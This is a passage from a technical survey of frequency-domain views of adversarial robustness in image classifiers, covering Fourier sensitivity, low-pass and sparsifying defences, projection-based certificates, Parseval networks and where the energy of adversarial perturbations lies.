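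The ImageNet maps, made with a norm of 15.7 over the whole validation set, showed the same contrast between natural training and Gaussian noise. They also included AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, which gave the largest robust region around the centre.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model behind a low-pass filter and tested it on images with altered contrast, a change whose energy lies mainly at low frequencies. The filter lets most of that energy through, so under the energy explanation it should neither help nor hurt accuracy much. But accuracy on these images fell from 82.3 per cent without the filter to 69.2 per cent with it, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.3 to 92.4 per cent. They attribute results of this kind to a greater reliance on low frequencies, which makes a model more vulnerable to changes there.

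Heat maps do not always predict a model's accuracy on corrupted images. When the same researchers trained a model on random noise with the average spectrum of fog, its heat map showed greater robustness to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog was 46.3 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for a naturally trained model. One likely reason is that a spectrum shows how much of each wave is present but not how the waves line up. The effects of separate waves add in a linear model but can interact in a network.

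### Sensitivity from the gradient

A norm of 4 is also large, four times the ℓ2 budget that Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their own measure works at the opposite extreme, with the response to infinitesimally small changes. It rests on a short piece of calculus. Write the image as x = F†X, where X is its spectrum. A small change dX in the spectrum changes the image by F†dX, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to X as

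(F†)†∇f(x) = F∇f(x).

Transforming the gradient with respect to the pixels gives the model's sensitivity at each frequency. This holds for any unitary transform, including the orthonormal DCT. By Parseval's identity, the squared sensitivities add up to ‖∇f‖².

Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the gradient of the loss over the three colour channels, transformed it and added up the energy in rings of equal distance from frequency 0. Leaving out frequency 0, they divided each ring's energy by the total to get shares P₁, P₂ and so on, which they averaged over 1,000 validation images. Adding the shares up to the edge of a circular low-pass filter gives an estimate of ρ for that filter.

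| Data and training | Where sensitivity was greatest |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard training | Middle frequencies, with a wide spread |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard training | High frequencies |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), standard training | Low frequencies |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, adversarial training | Low frequencies |

On ImageNet, sensitivity varied with architecture. InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was sensitive to middle and high ones. On this evidence, the same low-pass filter would remove much of a standard CIFAR-10 model's sensitivity but little of an SVHN model's. The spectra of gradient-based perturbations closely resembled these sensitivity profiles, as expected of attacks that follow the gradient.

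The two methods agree on the main points. When Krishnamachari and colleagues added single waves to the images, the standard CIFAR-10 model made most errors at middle to high frequencies and the SVHN model at low to middle ones, in line with the gradients. The methods differ on Gaussian noise augmentation, which greatly changed the heat maps but moved the gradient profile only slightly towards low frequencies. This may be partly because the Pₖ are shares, so a training method that shrank the gradient equally at every frequency would reduce errors throughout a heat map without changing any Pₖ.

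Because the measure is differentiable, it can also serve as a training target. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a loss term that penalises the shares outside a chosen band, which let them change which frequencies a model is sensitive to without filtering any images. On CIFAR-10 images filtered to a radius of 5, a model trained to rely on low frequencies scored 78.3 per cent, against 18.6 per cent for a standard one. Its accuracy on unfiltered images was lower, at 87.1 per cent against 94.9 per cent.

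### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both approaches. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses heat maps to compare networks before and after pruning removes most of their weights. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures sensitivity in low, middle and high bands and treats the low-frequency share as a sign of bias toward simple functions. That share corresponds to ρ for a low-pass filter.

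Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested filtering directly in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They attacked unfiltered models and then passed the adversarial images through low-pass filters of increasing width, so the attacker was oblivious to the filter. On convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same for adversarial and clean images when the filter kept only low frequencies. As the filter admitted higher frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40 per cent and then fell to zero. On vision transformers, accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for adversarial images than for clean ones even when the filter kept only low frequencies.

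Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. The finding on transformers is hard to reconcile with the gradient profile from ImageNet, where a transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. However, the two results come from different datasets and different measurements. Filtering a fixed attack measures the combined effect of the perturbation's content and the model's sensitivity in each band, whereas the gradient measures only the sensitivity. Both results imply that a cut-off suited to one architecture may be wrong for another.

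Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) present the most serious difficulty for this view in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They studied networks made more robust to attack by training them to match recordings of activity in human visual cortex. They estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band from the spectrum of successful perturbations against it. Across these networks and their controls, reliance on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. For frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, the correlation was 0.87.

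Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same robustness by changing which frequencies networks rely on. In 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all frequencies outside a target band, which made new networks rely more on that band. Steering networks towards 28 to 56 cycles per image made them less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies gave at best modest gains, even though it shifted the networks' reliance much further than the brain recordings had. They suggest that the shift in frequencies is a by-product of learning more brain-like representations, and not the main source of the robustness.

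This result is consistent with the algebra but limits what the algebra can explain. In the linear model, the distance to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, and ρ determines only the factor by which a filter changes it. If two models have the same ρ and their signals lie entirely in the retained band, a filter multiplies the distance by 1/√ρ in both, but one may start ten times closer to the boundary than the other.

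## The view that projection can limit an adaptive attacker under stated conditions

In the linear model, a filter weakens an adaptive attacker with an ℓ2 budget only if the model was sensitive in the removed band. Some researchers have looked for protection that depends less on the model, and argue that keeping few dimensions of the input can limit even an adaptive attacker if the retained subspace has the right shape for the attacker's budget. They still calculate energy, but they use the largest amount that any permitted perturbation can keep instead of the amount that a typical perturbation loses.

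### The most that a projection can let through

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, measure this worst case with an operator norm. For a projection P and a budget in the ℓq norm, it is

κ = the maximum of ‖Pδ‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖_q ≤ 1.

An attacker with budget ε can get a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most κε through the projection, which limits its energy to κ²ε².

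For an ℓ2 budget, κ = 1 for every nonzero projection, because the attacker can place the whole perturbation in the retained subspace. Even if the projection keeps only one dimension out of a million, the largest possible ℓ2 perturbation is as large as before. Any protection against this attacker has to come from how the model responds to perturbations in that subspace.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the shape of the subspace matters. If the input has N entries and the projection keeps K dimensions, κ lies between √K and √N. The upper limit is immediate, since N entries of size at most 1 have a total energy of at most N. For the lower limit, give each entry of δ a random sign, +1 or −1. The energy that passes is

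‖Pδ‖² = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ δᵢδⱼ.

The product δᵢδⱼ averages 0 when i and j differ and equals 1 when they are the same, so the average energy is ΣPᵢᵢ, which is K for a projection. Some pattern of signs must have at least the average energy, so κ² is at least K.

The energy account uses this same average. A random pattern of ±ε has energy Nε², and a filter keeps Kε² of it on average, a share of K/N. For the worst permitted perturbation, the filter keeps κ²ε², which can be anything from Kε² to Nε². For the mask of radius 28 on a 224 × 224 image, K = 3,249 and N = 50,176, so κ must lie between 57 and 224.

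### Constant shifts and square waves

A low-pass filter that keeps the average brightness always has κ = √N, the largest possible value. Brightening every pixel by ε uses the whole ℓ∞ budget and creates a perturbation with energy Nε². This perturbation lies entirely at frequency 0, so the filter passes all of it. Narrowing the filter until it keeps only the average brightness reduces K to 1 but doesn't lower κ.

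The filter does not remove a small change in brightness. Many classifiers will ignore such a change, but a limit that depends only on the filter must also hold for classifiers that don't.

Dropping frequency 0 from the retained band changes little. Awasthi and colleagues show that κ for an ℓ∞ budget equals the largest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of any vector of length 1 in the subspace. The reason is that the best perturbation for pushing along a direction v takes the sign of v at each entry, and this gives a push of ‖v‖₁. For a single wave scaled to length 1, v = √(2/N) cos(2πkt/N + φ), where t numbers the samples and k is neither 0 nor N/2. The average of |cos| over all phases φ is 2/π, so at least one phase gives

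‖v‖₁ ≥ √(2/N) · N · 2/π = (2√2/π)√N ≈ 0.90√N.

Every band filter that keeps at least one frequency and its mirror image therefore has κ of at least 0.90√N. This means that some permitted perturbation still has, after filtering, at least 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the largest energy that the budget allows.

That perturbation is a square wave, which alternates between runs of +ε and runs of −ε. Its slowest component, the fundamental, is a sine wave of the same frequency and carries 8/π² of the energy. The rest is in waves at three times that frequency, five times that frequency and so on. The fundamental has an amplitude of 4ε/π, or about 1.27ε, so a filter that keeps only this wave lowers the energy but raises the largest change to any sample by 27 per cent.

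For the mask of radius 28, a suitable perturbation consists of vertical stripes eight pixels wide. The pattern repeats 14 times across the image, which is inside the retained band, and its next frequency component repeats 42 times, which is outside it. The filter keeps 82 per cent of the perturbation's energy and raises the largest pixel change to 1.26ε. These figures differ slightly from those for an ideal square wave because an image has a finite number of pixels. The same filter would remove 93.5 per cent of the energy of a perturbation spread evenly across all frequencies.

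κ is small only if every vector in the subspace concentrates its energy on few entries. Cropping an image does this perfectly. A central square of 57 by 57 pixels has the same number of dimensions as the mask of radius 28, but the attacker can use only the pixels inside it.

| Projection keeping 3,249 of 50,176 dimensions | κ for an ℓ∞ budget | Worst-case energy kept, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
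| Central crop of 57 × 57 pixels | 57 | 6.5% |
| Fourier band without frequency 0 | at least 202 | at least 81% |
| Fourier low-pass filter | 224 | 100% |

The crop has the best possible κ but would ruin most photographs, while the low-pass filter keeps most of a photograph's energy but has the worst possible κ. Preserving the image conflicts with achieving a good κ because natural images have most of their energy in smooth patterns that extend over many pixels, and small changes to each pixel add up in these patterns.

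### Sparsifying front ends

A wavelet is a short oscillation that covers only part of an image, so a few wavelets can represent an edge or a pen stroke without involving every pixel. The defense in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) computes an image's wavelet coefficients, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero before passing the image to the classifier.

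Their front end selects which coefficients to keep for each input, whereas a band filter keeps the same ones for every input. With the selection fixed, the front end is an orthogonal projection. But the selection is not linear, and a large enough perturbation can change it.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues analyse a linear model with weights w and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget. Without the front end, the best perturbation is ε · sign(w), which changes the output by ε‖w‖₁. An oblivious attacker submits the same perturbation to the defended model. An adaptive attacker uses ε · sign(Pw) and changes the output by ε‖Pw‖₁. They assume that the weights are random and independent, with a mean and median of zero. Under this assumption, for large K and N, the front end reduces the oblivious attacker's effect to K/N of the undefended effect.

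The result for the adaptive attacker is weaker. The fraction is at most K/N multiplied by a power of log N. The proof also requires localized basis functions, whose ℓ1 norms grow no faster than log N. Fourier waves don't meet this condition because their ℓ1 norms grow like √N. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore expect wavelets to work better than the DCT, whose waves also extend across the whole image.

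With Gaussian weights, one can see exactly what localization contributes. Entry i of Pw then has √Pᵢᵢ times the standard deviation of the original weight, so the adaptive attacker keeps, on average, a fraction

(1/N) Σᵢ √Pᵢᵢ

of the undefended effect. A crop has Pᵢᵢ = 1 at K entries and 0 elsewhere, which gives K/N. A Fourier band filter treats all positions alike, so Pᵢᵢ = K/N everywhere and the fraction is √(K/N). If K/N is 2 per cent, the adaptive attacker keeps 2 per cent of the effect against the crop and 14 per cent against the band filter.

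The band filter's factor is √ρ, as in the ℓ2 calculation, because random weights have about K/N of their energy in any fixed band. This reduction depends on the weights being random and disappears if training has already confined them to the retained band.

In the experiments on MNIST, a linear classifier distinguished 3s from 7s, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.64 to 0.25 per cent. With a front end that kept 2 per cent of the wavelet coefficients, and a classifier retrained on its output, accuracy was 98.37 per cent against the oblivious attacker and 95.37 per cent against the adaptive one. An earlier version of the work, *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018), used a different wavelet and found similar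 losses in accuracy, of about 1 and 4 per cent.

The analysis also requires that the perturbation not change which coefficients are kept. This is guaranteed if the smallest kept coefficient exceeds 2ε times the largest ℓ1 norm among the basis functions. On a digit image of 784 pixels, the constant Fourier basis function has an ℓ1 norm of 28, so with ε = 0.1 the smallest kept coefficient would have to exceed 5.6 to meet this condition. The threshold is lower for localized basis functions because their ℓ1 norms are smaller.

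When the perturbation budget was too large for the condition to hold, the adaptive attack did less damage than the oblivious one because it targeted the coefficients selected from the clean image, while the front end had switched to others. Recomputing the selection at each step made the attack stronger again.

For neural networks, the same team uses the fact that the most common unit, the ReLU, either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero. As long as a perturbation switches few units on or off, the network behaves almost like a linear model. They trained a small convolutional network on all ten digits and attacked it using PGD with 100 random starts and a budget of 0.2. Accuracy fell to 5.12 per cent without the front end and 61.04 per cent with it.

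This second figure depended heavily on the attack. With the front end in place, accuracy was 85.35 per cent under the single-step fast gradient sign method and 74.97 per cent under a multi-step version. Under PGD, accuracy was 65.48 per cent when the attack used the projection for the current image, and 61.04 per cent when it also refined its estimate of which coefficients the front end would keep. Each improvement in the attack lowered the figure, so a better attack might lower it further.

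### Certificates from projection and noise

A mathematical guarantee avoids this uncertainty. In 2018, Bafna and colleagues published a defence against attacks that alter only a few pixels. It kept an image's largest DCT coefficients, but Tramèr and colleagues later broke it with an adaptive attack. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) cite this failure as a direct reason for their work on projections that come with a proof.

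In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) combine a projection with randomized smoothing and obtain two kinds of guarantee. Randomized smoothing, which most methods in this area build on, takes a vote over noisy copies of the input to guarantee robustness within an ℓ2 radius R.

The guarantee for ℓ2 budgets improves because the classifier tolerates stronger noise. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√N when it fills the whole space, but only σ√K when it stays inside the subspace. For the same noise length, σ can be √(N/K) times larger, and the radius R is proportional to σ for given vote shares. The projection doesn't shrink the attacker's perturbation, since κ = 1.

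For the 32 × 32 colour channels of CIFAR-10 images and K = 200, σ could be multiplied by up to 2.26, but half that factor, 1.13, worked best. When at least 35 per cent of images were certified at a radius of 1, clean accuracy was about 65 per cent with the projection and about 50 per cent with an earlier smoothing method. The earlier method did better at very small radii.

The guarantee for ℓ∞ budgets does use κ. If a classifier that receives only Px has ℓ2 radius R₂, its ℓ∞ radius is at least R₂/κ. To see why, suppose a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε changes the classifier's answer. Then Pδ changes it too, because P² = P. The ℓ2 norm of Pδ is at least R₂ and at most κε, so ε must be at least R₂/κ.

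Computing κ exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Awasthi and colleagues therefore wrote a fast algorithm that returns an upper bound, since an underestimate would invalidate the guarantee. For their projection of CIFAR-10 images, the bound was 30.22, compared with √3072 ≈ 55.4 for a classifier without a projection. The same ℓ2 radius therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius 1.8 times as large with the projection as without it.

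The ℓ∞ budget in this result limits changes to DCT coefficients, not pixels, and this reverses the earlier conclusion about low-pass filters. Suppose a mask keeps 200 of a channel's 1,024 DCT coefficients. If the attacker may change each coefficient by at most ε, only 200 of those changes get through, so κ = √200 ≈ 14, the lowest value possible for a projection onto 200 dimensions. If the attacker may instead change each pixel by at most ε, the same mask has κ = 32, the highest value possible, provided it keeps the average.

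The reason is that the DCT budget excludes the attacks that a low-pass filter cannot stop. Brightening all 1,024 pixels of a channel by c changes a single DCT coefficient by 32c. With an ℓ2 radius of 1, the certified ℓ∞ radius in DCT coordinates is 1/30.22, or about 0.033. This limits a constant shift to about 0.001 per pixel, which is about a quarter of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

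Awasthi and colleagues defend their choice of budget with a demonstration on CIFAR-10 images. They added random changes to a few DCT coefficients while keeping every pixel within 0.09 of its original value. When they put the whole change into one coefficient, people could see it despite its small ℓ∞ norm in pixels. This supports limiting changes to both pixels and DCT coefficients, but it does not turn a guarantee for DCT coefficients into one for pixels.

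Pfrommer and colleagues use the energy split most directly. Their classifier receives only the projected input, so its guarantee covers every perturbation with ‖Pδ‖ ≤ R, however large the removed part is. If a filter removes 99 per cent of a perturbation's energy, the perturbation can have norm 10R and still be certain to fail. Their theory holds for any set of orthonormal directions, so it would apply to a Fourier band filter, but their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN use principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most.

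They compare guarantees by the volume of the region covered, and their region is many orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones. The volume comes from directions in which the images barely vary. Blocking those directions is useful because attacks confined to them succeeded against classifiers without the projection. But an adaptive attacker can stay inside the retained subspace, where the guarantee still extends only to R.

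### A certificate for point clouds

Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, apply a different method, FreqCert, to point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that laser scanners produce. FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours to form a graph, which it uses to define waves over the object. It finds the frequency at which each point responds most strongly, draws 32 overlapping groups of points from different frequency bands, classifies each group and takes a majority vote. On ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects, they report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii up to 0.12, while ordinary randomized smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02.

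The published proof does not establish these radii. It assumes that the classifier's vote on a group stays the same if the group's membership does. That is true in earlier voting defences, where the attacker adds or deletes a few points and leaves most groups untouched. Here the attacker may move every point slightly, so a group's coordinates, and therefore its vote, can change even if its membership does not. The proof also treats the waves as fixed, although they depend on the distances between points and change when the points move.

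The algebra also has errors. One step relies on 2x + x² being less than x/2 for x below 1/4, which is false for every positive x. Another replaces the factor 1/(4√K) in the threshold for a single point with √K/8 in the final radius. With K = 128 retained frequencies, this makes the final radius 64 times larger than the threshold supports. Correcting this factor alone would reduce a radius of 0.12 to about 0.002.

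Zhou and colleagues do not yet have a certificate, but their measured results under attack do not depend on the proof and are evidence of a useful defence. Against PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.25, FreqCert kept 74.8 per cent accuracy with one standard network, compared with 70.6 and 68.6 per cent for two earlier defences.

### How much the network amplifies what remains

The FreqCert proof lacks a limit on how far the classifier's output can move when its input moves a little, which any guarantee based on energy needs. The usual measure is the network's Lipschitz constant, Λ. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) show in *Parseval Networks* that an attack with budget ε can raise the average loss by at most λΛε, where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is at most √2 for the standard classification loss.

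When a projection precedes the network and Λ is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the limit becomes λΛκε, where the filter determines κ and the network determines Λ. For an ℓ2 budget, κ = 1, so the filter can help only by removing directions in which the network stretches distances most. In the linear model, this lowers Λ from ‖w‖ to ‖Pw‖, a reduction by the familiar factor √ρ.

Λ can be very large in a deep network because the layers' factors multiply. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 could stretch them by a factor of more than 3,000 in total. If a filter removed 99 per cent of a perturbation's energy, its norm would fall by 90 per cent, but six such layers could stretch it back past its original size.

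Parseval networks aim to prevent this by keeping every layer's factor at or below 1. They are named after Parseval tight frames, which extend orthogonal matrices to non-square matrices. If the rows of a weight matrix W are orthogonal and have length 1, then WWᵀ = I, and W keeps the part of its input that lies in the span of its rows and discards the rest. As with a band filter, the output therefore cannot have more energy than the input.

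Ordinary training would soon destroy this property, so Cisse and colleagues follow each training step with a correction:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes each singular value s of W, the factor by which W stretches a particular direction, to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.1, a value of 1.1 falls to 1.077 and a value of 0.9 rises to 0.917, so repeated corrections move all the singular values towards 1. Parseval networks take a weighted average of the outputs of several layers where ordinary networks add them, because a sum could also increase the energy. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Parseval networks matched the best clean accuracy of the time and withstood attacks better than ordinary networks.

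The limit is approximate, however, because one correction per step leaves the rows only nearly orthogonal. According to *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), the method also does not strictly enforce the limit because it does not cover batch normalization layers. These layers rescale the signals inside a network and can amplify them again.

Even a network with Λ = 1 would need a large margin behind a low-pass filter to guarantee that its answer does not change. The guarantee holds if the gap between its two highest scores exceeds √2κε. For a 224 × 224 greyscale image and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this threshold is 9.9 when κ = 224. It would fall to 2.5 if a subspace with κ = 57 could represent the image equally well.

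## Where the energy of adversarial perturbations lies

A low-pass filter leaves some permitted perturbations unchanged, such as a uniform change in brightness, but standard attacks may rarely produce them. The energy account is about the perturbations that attacks produce, and its first premise is that their energy is spread widely across frequencies.

Many papers describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call this a misconception. They attribute it to the perturbations being invisible to people and to the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as defences, mostly in experiments on CIFAR-10.

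### Absolute and relative spectra

A perturbation can be "high-frequency" in two senses. In the absolute sense, it has more energy at high frequencies than at low ones. In the relative sense, the ratio of its energy to the image's is greater at high frequencies than at low ones. Because an image's energy falls steeply with frequency, a perturbation can easily be high-frequency only in the relative sense.

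In a common rough model of photographs, the energy per Fourier coefficient falls as 1/r², where r is the distance from frequency 0. The table compares an image that follows this model with two perturbations, one with equal energy in every coefficient and one whose energy per coefficient falls as 1/r.

| Frequency r | Image energy | Flat perturbation | As a share of the image | Falling perturbation | As a share of the image |
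|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 409,600 | 1 | 0.0002% | 64 | 0.016% |
| 4 | 25,600 | 1 | 0.004% | 16 | 0.063% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1 | 0.063% | 4 | 0.25% |
| 64 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |

The falling perturbation has 64 times as much energy per coefficient at the lowest frequency as at the highest, but its energy as a share of the image's energy is 64 times larger at the highest frequency than at the lowest. Any perturbation whose spectrum falls less steeply than the image's will look high-frequency when measured relative to the image.

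A low-pass filter improves the signal-to-perturbation ratio in both cases, but not equally. The number of coefficients at distance r is proportional to r, so a circular filter of radius 28 out of 112 keeps a sixteenth of the flat perturbation's energy and a quarter of the falling one's. The relative spectrum shows which frequencies are worth removing, but calculating how much of the perturbation removing them eliminates requires the absolute spectrum.

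Researchers use both kinds of measure. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* uses a relative one, the percentage change in each amplitude. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also use a relative measure in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*. They split clean and attacked images into wavelet bands and calculated the cosine similarity between the two versions of each band. If a perturbation is perpendicular to the image's content in a band and has 1 per cent of that content's energy, the similarity is 0.995. If the energies are equal, it is 0.71. The same perturbation therefore lowers the similarity most where the image is weakest. When they used eight bands, the similarity was lowest in two that they describe as high-frequency components of low-frequency bands. The band they label as the highest had the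 third-lowest similarity.

### How the spectrum follows the model

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every image in a test set, kept the perturbations that succeeded and averaged their amplitude at each frequency. The average was almost uniform across frequencies for a model with ordinary training, but for an adversarially trained model it was concentrated at low frequencies and resembled the spectrum of natural images.

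The near-uniform spectrum supports the energy account for ordinary models, although Yin and colleagues also correctly describe it as high-frequency relative to natural images. The account's premise fails for the adversarially trained model. If a perturbation has the same spectrum as the image, every band filter keeps the same share of both, so the signal-to-perturbation ratio doesn't change.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added a third kind of training. For each of three datasets, they trained one ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) on ordinary images, one on low-pass filtered images, and one with adversarial training. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, then averaged the perturbations' spectra over 2,000 test images.

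The perturbations against the network trained on filtered images shifted towards low frequencies. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, their spectra showed the outline of the square of frequencies that the training filter had kept. The attack was run without a filter in front of the network, so this pattern came from the network's own gradients.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
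|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| Training on low-pass filtered images | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial training | 81.98% | 51.69% |

Training on filtered images changed where the perturbations lay but gave almost no protection. Perturbations against the adversarially trained network also lay at low frequencies, and that network withstood about half of the attacks.

To find out which frequencies in a perturbation did the most damage, Huang and colleagues filtered the perturbation and added what was left to an intact image. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the low-frequency part did more. The networks' Fourier heat maps fit this pattern, with the Tiny ImageNet network much more vulnerable to low-frequency waves.

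### How the spectrum follows the data

Maiya and colleagues had already argued that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. During PGD attacks on ResNet-18 networks, they took the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT and averaged the result over each validation set. With ordinary training, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Adversarial training moved the CIFAR-10 gradient towards low frequencies and further concentrated the Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet gradients.

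The contrast persisted in networks trained on shrunken images from the other two datasets, so the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, doesn't seem to explain it. It also persisted with a different architecture and with an ℓ2 budget instead of an ℓ∞ budget.

Another of their experiments suggests why the datasets differ. They trained networks on images from which they had deleted 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of the cosine frequencies, then tested them on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on Tiny ImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network can apparently learn its classes from finer detail, and an attacker can exploit its response to that detail.

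These results are better evidence about sensitivity than about energy. A gradient shows how strongly the model responds at each frequency, but an attack need not distribute its energy in the same proportions. Maiya and colleagues also adjusted the contrast of their plots by histogram equalization, so the plots show which frequencies rank higher but not by how much.

Shao and colleagues measured energy directly. They attacked 11 ResNet-18 networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes, using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and analysed an average of about 1,900 successful perturbations per network. In all 11, the perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones, which at first seems to contradict the finding for ImageNet.

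Part of this rise may come from how they added up the energy. They describe summing it over all directions at each distance from frequency 0 in one place, and averaging it in another. If they summed it, the profile would rise even if the energy per coefficient were flat, and could rise even if it fell slightly, because each doubling of frequency covers four times as many coefficients as the one below. For a flat perturbation, 75 per cent of the energy up to 112 cycles per image lies between 56 and 112.

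### Why accuracy rises and then falls

As the filter widened in the test by Chen and colleagues, the accuracy of convolutional networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to a peak of about 40 per cent and then fell. A very narrow filter removes so much of the image that the network fails even on clean images. Widening the filter restores image detail, which improves accuracy at first. Past the peak, the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation reduce accuracy more than the extra detail improves it.

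The peak is low partly because these networks had not learned to classify blurred images. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 46.71 per cent on clean images when the filter kept 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, and 80.58 per cent when it kept 20 × 20. The errors on the other 60 per cent of images at the 40 per cent peak therefore can't all be attributed to the perturbations.

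The same pattern appeared in four convolutional networks, on three datasets and under four attacks. The attacks included AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation. The filter width at the peak varied with the dataset, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in image size and resolution.

They also ran a test without blurring, in which they combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean version, and the other way round, so every test image had a full spectrum. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked image caused most of the damage in an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it in an adversarially trained one. These results agree with the spectra Yin and colleagues found, and they are more convincing than the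 comparison of blurred images because missing detail can't explain them.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the logarithm of the ratio of the attacked image's amplitude to the clean image's, averaged over 1,000 images. The difference was concentrated at high frequencies. But because this measures change relative to the clean image, a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would produce a similar plot.

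Findings on vision transformers are less consistent. Two earlier studies support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that low and middle frequencies cause the damage. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to high-frequency perturbations. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that transformers rely more on low frequencies and on phase, which determines how the waves line up.

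*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports quite different results using DeepFool, an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The perturbations covered almost the entire cosine spectrum for a transformer, but were mostly at low frequencies for two convolutional networks. The choice of attack may explain some of the disagreement, since PGD maximizes the loss within a fixed perturbation size, while DeepFool stops at the decision boundary.

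### The norm and the attack algorithm

Maiya and colleagues point out that taking the sign of the gradient, as attacks with an ℓ∞ budget usually do, turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content.

A single-step attack perturbs the input according to the signs of the gradient's entries. If those entries are normally distributed with mean zero, about 64 per cent (2/π) of the perturbation's energy lies along the gradient. The other 36 per cent is perpendicular to the gradient and spreads over a wider range of frequencies. In a linear model, this perpendicular part has no effect on the output, so a filter that keeps all the frequencies in the weights could remove up to 36 per cent of the perturbation's energy without weakening the attack.

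The choice of norm has made little difference in measurements so far. Shao and colleagues found very similar profiles for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, for single-step and multi-step attacks, and for three sizes of ℓ∞ budget.

A different kind of algorithm can have a much larger effect on where the energy lies. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) optimised perturbations in an image generator's compressed representation instead of in pixels. The energy of these perturbations was concentrated near frequency 0, while attacks on the pixels had broader spectra.

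### Stickers and patches

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels by any amount but can't change the rest. Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, studied black and white stickers that make a classifier misread stop signs. They plotted the spectra of a clean sign and a stickered one and saw no significant difference, so they called filtering the input "a questionable defense".

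This was a comparison by eye of one pair of images, and the spectrum of the sign itself could easily hide that of the sticker. But there is also a reason to expect a sticker to survive a low-pass filter. In an image 32 pixels wide, a uniform square 8 pixels wide has 82 per cent of its energy in the lowest 7 × 7 frequencies, which are 4.8 per cent of the total. A perturbation with its energy spread evenly over all frequencies would have only 4.8 per cent of it there.

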